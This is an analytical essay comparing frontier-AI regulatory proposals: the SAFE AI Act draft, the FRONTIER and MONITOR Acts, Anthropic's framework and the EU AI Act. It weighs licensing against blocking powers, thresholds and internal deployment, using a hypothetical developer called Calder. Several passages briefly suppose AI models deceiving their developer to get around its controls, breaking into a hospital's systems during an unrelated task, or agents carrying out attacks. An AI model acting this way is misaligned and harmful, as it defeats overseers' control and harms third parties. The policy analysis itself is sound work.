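The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2, but have not introduced a bill. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

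The draft is best classified as a blocking power backed by mandatory standards. American car regulation works similarly. A carmaker certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards and may sell it without waiting for approval, but the government can order a recall. The SAFE AI Act would be stricter because officials would test the product before release. If Calder had to wait for the results, a slow test could delay Calder 4 as much as a license would.

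Two other provisions go beyond anything in the rival bills. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Calder 4 broke into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task, the hospital could seek damages from Calder even if nobody had told the model to attack. The second would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the resources used to develop them, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

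In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The secretary would receive it almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, government testing and the federal standards might not start until July 2028. Until then, the secretary could stop a model in an emergency but would have no evaluators inside the companies to warn of the danger.

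### Anthropic's framework

The framework for legislation that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but its financial test leaves out some companies that the July bill would reach. Consider three developers:

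- One earns $600 million a year and has trained its largest model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's framework covers it, but the July bill does not.
- Another has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The framework covers it fully. Under the July bill, it would only have to publish model reports and report incidents.
- A third earns $100 million a year, spends $400 million a year and has trained a model of the same size as the second company's. The framework leaves it out, while the July bill treats it as a large developer because its spending over three years exceeds $1 billion.

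Covered developers would have to test their models for the four risks in Amodei's June essay. They would have to publish the results with each major release, and publish a broader risk report at least every six months. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, while the July FRONTIER Act allows three.

An outside evaluator would review the unredacted version of the latest risk report and have access to the developer's most capable models. The framework ties this review to the risk reports and doesn't require the evaluator to finish before each release. Calder could therefore publish its own test results and start selling Calder 4 while the evaluator was still working.

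An agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the violation. It could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases. This is a blocking power, though it mostly applies to the developer's future models.

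Anthropic offers legislators a choice of several limits on the agency. One would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of a model's danger. Suppose officials believe that Calder 4 could help someone make a pathogen, but Calder and a well-qualified evaluator with full access have both concluded that the risk is low. The officials could not act on their belief, but they could challenge the review as inadequate if the evaluator had been given only three days.

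Another limit would require the agency to sue rather than impose penalties itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could take temporary measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them. A further option would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast appeal. The framework also allows a government body to eventually take over the evaluator's role.

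The draft bill leaked in October adopted a narrow version of this framework. The framework's fourth violation requires a significant risk, whereas the draft required an imminent one. The framework also suggested assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund. The draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which the framework had advised against unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals.

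In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would create another blocking power. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, and developers could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan reported that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

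### How Europe can withdraw a model it never approved

The European Union already has a broadly similar law, the AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to start selling the model.

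Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Calder, 3% would be $300 million, as much as Calder 4 earns in 60 days. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

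Altman's 2025 complaint about late European launches could still be fair, because a developer may delay a release while it completes the required work or tries to understand the rules. The Act mainly concerns models that a developer puts on the European market, so the Commission's authority over models kept in-house is less certain.

### The designs compared

The table shows what each proposal does when the government makes no decision.

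| Proposal | Who tests | If no decision comes | Power over a dangerous model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developer, subject to audits | No release | Refuse a license | License |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Energy Department | No release until the developer has complied | Fines for releasing it without complying | Neither, but close to a license |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers, with licensed verifiers for the largest | Release goes ahead | Emergency orders | Blocking power |
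| FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Independent verifiers | Release goes ahead | Block it | Blocking power |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release | Refuse approval | License |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Release goes ahead if the model meets federal standards | Block it, or halt it in an emergency | Blocking power |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developer and an outside evaluator | Release goes ahead | Fines, bans on further models and, in extreme cases, limits on current ones | Blocking power |
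| EU AI Act | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Release goes ahead | Restrict, withdraw or recall it | Blocking power |

Several of the blocking powers would apply to a company's internal use of models, which a release license would not cover. The July FRONTIER Act applies its incident reporting, verification and emergency orders to models that a developer uses only in-house. It also requires large developers to summarize the risks of internal use about every three months. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would test a model before the developer's own staff used it. Anthropic's risk reports would cover in-house models only if they were substantially riskier than those on sale.

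### What developers and trade groups have said

Developers have said more about regulation in general than about particular bills. Microsoft and OpenAI both supported licensing in 2023, the year of the Blumenthal and Hawley framework. When the senators proposed their testing bill in 2025, Amodei was calling for disclosure rules. However, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he had not endorsed the bill.

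Organizations representing industry, civil society and labor, which usually disagree, all opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fathom, which advocates for private verifiers, supported the FRONTIER Act that followed.

MONITOR and the draft SAFE AI Act appeared in the first week of December, so developers had only a few days to react, but their earlier statements suggest where they might stand. MONITOR requires the kind of pre-approval that Microsoft's Brad Smith warned against in 2025 and that OpenAI ruled out in its June blueprint. The SAFE AI Act has much in common with the principles Amodei published on November 30, including embedded evaluators, limits on automated AI research and a blocking power that covers internal use. Amodei might still object to its liability rule or to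 government-set standards, neither of which was among his five principles.

### The bills' prospects

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks state AI bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. That record favors the FRONTIER Act over MONITOR, though it predates the Fable 5 shutdown and the attacks by OpenAI's agents.

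A bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, as most legislation does. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a sponsor from each party, though Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill does too. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". That same month, President Trump, who could veto any of the bills, called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

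## Which objections survive the narrower designs

The six objections were first made against a broad license like the one Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023. Two later designs are narrower. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would require approval only for advanced models and leave the testing to independent verifiers. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let developers release models without approval, and an agency could act only after finding one of four listed violations. Several objections to MONITOR depend on whether it sets a deadline and allows appeals.

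### Protection for incumbents

MONITOR's scope only partly answers this objection. According to Senator Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill concerns "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", so a company that adapts small models for hospitals would presumably never have to apply. But a start-up that reached the frontier would need both a verifier and an approval, and would face a regulator that already knew Calder well.

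Anthropic's framework exempts companies as small as Marsh, so Marsh would pay nothing and its investors would not have to worry about a refusal. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also set a threshold, at $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner. The objection barely applies to companies below such a threshold.

The narrower designs still impose a cost on companies that cross the threshold. Khan, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it enters the frontier tier. She says the effect on competition depends on where the threshold sits and who pays for compliance. Anthropic's proposed ban on deploying further models would also hurt small companies more than large ones, because Calder could rely on revenue from its existing products for longer than a newcomer could.

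### Regulators' competence

Under MONITOR, the verifiers would supply the skilled testers and the authority would judge their reports. Judging reports is a smaller job than testing, but an official who can't tell a good biological evaluation from a poor one can only approve it blindly or delay it. A shortage of either verifiers or officials would still hold up releases.

Officials would need less expertise under Anthropic's framework. They could check whether a developer has published a risk report without knowing any biology, though they would need to know some to decide whether an evaluator had enough time and access. The evaluators would judge the danger, but Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The framework would still require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

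The objection therefore applies to private employees instead of public ones. Money could solve part of the problem, and the framework suggests public or pooled funding for new evaluators. But hiring more evaluators would not supply the missing measurement methods. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, which correspond to two of Anthropic's four risks.

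### Verifying safety

The objection that tests can miss dangers applies almost as strongly to MONITOR, because its verifiers would use the same tests as everyone else and miss the same dangers. Their independence makes it less likely that someone hides a bad result, but it doesn't make a good result stronger evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic's framework avoids this objection in one sense, because officials who leave Calder 4 on the market haven't certified that it is safe. But uncertainty now favors release. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that Calder 4 could help a novice make a pathogen, but can't get the model to do it. Under MONITOR, she could decline to recommend approval. Under the framework, she would have to decide whether her suspicion amounts to a "significant risk", a term the framework does not define. If she decided that it didn't, the agency would have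 no grounds to act.

### False assurance

Official approval under MONITOR could make customers less cautious. The bill would leave stronger state laws in force, but that alone doesn't settle whether Calder could use its approval as a defense in a lawsuit. Congress would need to add a clause on that point.

The framework denies developers immunity for complying with federal rules. It would also require the evaluator to publish a review and state in it whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims. The developer could protect confidential information but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns. A hospital would then see an argument about the model's risks rather than a bare approval.

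Some false assurance would remain. Calder's lawyers could tell a jury that an agency with the power to act had read the risk report and done nothing. The agency's inaction would be weaker evidence of care than an approval, since the agency might never have examined the model.

### Delay

If MONITOR has no deadline, the objection about delay applies in full. A firm 30-day limit would resolve much of it. At $50 million a day, Calder's wait would cost the public $1.5 billion, and the review would be worthwhile if it had at least a 0.15% chance of preventing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

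Under Anthropic's framework, Calder could publish its test results and release the model the same day. This removes the routine delay, but service could still be interrupted suddenly, which can harm customers more. A hospital that has rebuilt its scheduling around Calder 4 would be harmed more by the model's withdrawal than by a two-month wait for its release.

The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) objected to the administration's restrictions because they imposed "non-public requirements" without notice. It warned that if customers cannot predict when they will lose access to American models, they may keep those models out of critical work, and developers may delay releases or move resources away from frontier research. Anthropic's framework would make the grounds for action public and restrict models already in use only in extreme cases, so customers could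 at least estimate the risk of losing access.

### Political control

If private verifiers did the tests, an official who disliked Calder 4's politics would have to pressure a verifier or overrule a favorable report to reject the model. But the official could still hold up its release by leaving the application unsigned, and could do the same with every new model.

Anthropic's optional limits on the agency come close to the narrow statute that Londoño called for in his Cato Institute article. Officials also couldn't punish a company like Calder by doing nothing, because it could release the model without waiting for them to act.

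Government officials could still influence the choice of evaluators. The framework suggests that the government might license or rate evaluators, so an official could give a low rating to one that had cleared a disfavored company. The framework also leaves export controls in place.

### When one remedy weakens another

MONITOR could limit delay by approving a model automatically if the authority missed its deadline, but an understaffed authority would then approve models it had not reviewed. Suppose it can review only 20 of the 30 models submitted in a year. If it reviews them in order of arrival, about a third of the dangerous ones will be released without a full review. If it instead screens all 30 quickly and reviews the 20 that look worst, and those 20 include 90% of the dangerous models, only a tenth of the dangerous models will be released without a full review.

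Congress could also let the screening result decide what happens when officials miss a deadline. A model that had shown no sign of a dangerous ability would be approved, and one that had shown such an ability would be refused. This rule fits what tests can prove. Developers of models with a dangerous ability would still have to wait for slow officials, but few developers should be in that position.

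Anthropic's proposal would bar agency officials from acting on their own assessment of a model, which makes political abuse harder but leaves the public dependent on private evaluators. A coalition led by advocacy groups objected to this kind of dependence in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its cosigners, including Consumer Reports and Encode, asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They also wanted mandatory, independent audits.

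Supporters of private verifiers have an answer to the complaint that companies would set their own standards. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends the bill by Obernolte and Trahan as "an independent crash test". CAISI would decide how much risk is acceptable, with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. Going to court doesn't help if the verifier misses the danger, because the attorney general's case starts with the verifier's finding.

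A compromise would let the agency order a second evaluation based on its own suspicion, but not block a release on that basis. The government would choose the second evaluator at random and pay it from a common fund. If each evaluator had a 20% chance of missing the danger and their errors were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. The real figure would be higher, since evaluators who use the same tests tend to miss the same things. Congress could limit the agency to one extra evaluation for each model, so officials couldn't wear a company down with repeated checks.

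LawAI, a legal research group, also thought the narrow designs could be fixed. It advised Congress not to pass the June draft of the Great American AI Act as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### How falling costs erode a threshold

A high coverage threshold protects new entrants, but it stops covering dangerous models as they become cheaper to build. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If training costs fell as fast, a capability that cost Calder $1 billion would cost another developer about $77 million a year later and $6 million after two years.

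Epoch AI estimated the cost of reaching a given test score, not the cost of training a model. For example, the price of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Faster chips and better software can lower that price without reducing the compute needed for training.

An older study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), measured training directly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set level of skill at predicting text had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The table applies both rates to a capability that costs $1 billion today. The figures for the slower rate leave out any change in the price of computing.

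| Years from now | If the cost falls 13-fold a year | If the cost falls 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77 million | $354 million |
| 2 | $6 million | $125 million |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $44 million |

If the compute requirement fell 13-fold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would drop below Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 11 months. At the slower rate, it would take 27 months. But the framework's financial test would exempt some developers sooner. Even at the slower rate, a company with little revenue could build the model for $354 million after a year, far less than the $1 billion in annual research spending that would bring it under the rules.

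The gap does harm mainly when the follower copies a model that the government had blocked or that was safe only behind strict safeguards. If a small company reproduced Calder 4's knowledge of pathogens without Calder's filters, the law would have delayed the danger by a year or two. That time could still be valuable if hospitals and vaccine makers used it to prepare.

A legislature could let the regulator lower the threshold as costs fall. Anthropic recommends reviewing the criteria at least once a year. The 2025 testing bill by Hawley and Blumenthal instead sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and, as Biometric Update reports, requires Congress to approve any change. Even a regulator with more freedom might be too slow. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a rulemaking power that requires public notice and comment. Khan values that process because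 an agency that freely updates its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable companies. But if a revision took a year and costs were falling 13-fold a year, the new threshold would be 13 times too high when it took effect.

A threshold that did keep up would cover many small companies, so the objection about incumbents would apply again. The $20 million compliance cost assumed earlier would be more than three times the training cost of a $6 million model.

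Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may eventually work better than one based on compute, but someone would have to test a model to learn whether the law covers it. The government could offer developers a free one-week check by two people. At IFP's estimate of staff costs, each check would cost about $15,000, so 1,000 a year would cost $15 million and occupy about 42 people. Only models that showed a dangerous ability would go on to the full process. Small developers of harmless models would avoid most of the expense, but the check would miss any ability that two people couldn't draw out in a week.

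### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Suppose Calder trains a model that is excellent at hacking and AI research, and decides never to sell it. Employees use it to build Calder 5. MONITOR's approval requirement would not apply, because Calder never releases the model.

Anthropic's framework does somewhat better, because Calder's risk report would have to cover such a model. Calder would also have to protect the model from theft and notify the government if the model greatly increased the risk by deceiving the company to get around its controls. But with a report only every six months and a new version every two and a half months, the model could help build two successors before it appeared in a report.

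Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required evaluators who found an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. This deadline would speed up the warning without shortening the assessment itself.

Other bills address the problem more directly. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators request a developer's figures on AI-driven research, including how much work the AI completed without human review. Evaluators would also test whether a model could do AI research by itself. The government would gain information but no new power to stop the research. The July FRONTIER Act did include such a power, for emergencies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, called that act "still a visibility bill at heart", but with "a big stick attached".

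Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the narrower idea of evaluating a model before it helps develop its successor. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new rules, but finds this idea more practical than a ban on recursive self-improvement. He doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without first deciding whether it covers, say, a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. Even for the narrower rule, he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough to be used this way.

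The SAFE AI Act draft gives both jobs to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its cosigners also want someone to examine models before internal deployment. These proposals answer Lorica's question about who decides, but they don't supply the criteria, since no accepted measure of recursive self-improvement exists yet. Officials would have to start with cruder rules, such as requiring a person to approve each major training run.

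### An open-weight model released abroad

Suppose the government has blocked Calder 4, and a foreign company beyond the reach of American courts publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. Congress could forbid American companies to host it, but neither MONITOR nor Anthropic's framework could stop people from downloading it. Criminals could use the foreign model while Calder's law-abiding customers still had nothing comparable.

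A supporter can reply that the block was useful until the foreign model appeared. If foreign developers were nine months behind, the public would have had nine months without either model. Anthropic's framework might lengthen that lead a little by having developers watch for distillation and share reports of it. Once the foreign model was available, though, blocking Calder 4 would protect few people, and the government would have good reason to reconsider.

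The framework's second part is a better response. It proposes investments that would make a biological attack or cyberattack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". Anthropic warns that stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years to build. A government that started building them only after the foreign release would be too late.

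The two designs differ more when the open-weight developer is American. MONITOR would require approval before publication, when refusal can still prevent the harm. Under Anthropic's framework, the company could publish first, and a later order to restrict access would not retrieve copies already downloaded. The company might hold back for fear of fines or a ban on its future models, but those penalties are a weak threat to a company with little money and no plans for another model.

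Congress could therefore require a license only for publishing the weights of the most capable models, and rely on a blocking power for models that developers keep on their own servers. This would protect against a release that nobody can reverse, but it would strengthen the objection about incumbents, because open-weight developers would have to wait while their closed competitors did not.

### How much of each objection remains

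The table ranks the objections by how much of each would remain if Congress drafted the designs well. For MONITOR, good drafting means a firm deadline, a short list of risks, a fast appeal and a clause denying immunity.

| Rank | Objection | Under MONITOR | Under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can verify safety | Nearly all | Most, as undetected dangers rather than false certificates |
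| 2 | Regulators lack competence | Much | Much, but mostly moved to evaluators |
| 3 | Political control | Some, at every release | A little, through the choice of evaluators |
| 4 | Protection for incumbents | Some | A little now, more if the threshold falls |
| 5 | Delay | Some, up to the deadline | Little, apart from sudden interruptions |
| 6 | False assurance | Some | Little |

The verification objection is the strongest of those that survive, because no wording of the law can make a passed test better evidence of safety than it is. The competence objection is nearly as strong, because both designs need skilled people soon after the law takes effect, and they need methods that nobody has invented yet.

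Political control ranks above protection for incumbents because it is harder to detect. Economists can count the companies that enter a market, but a developer that softens a model's answers to please an official may leave no record. The order could reverse if training costs fell quickly and the regulator lowered the threshold to match, since many more small companies would have to comply.

The objections about delay and false assurance rank last, because a deadline limits the harm from delay and a clause denying immunity removes the worst legal effect of false assurance. If MONITOR let officials take as long as they liked, delay would rank second, and political control would become a more serious objection too, because an official could punish a company simply by not answering.
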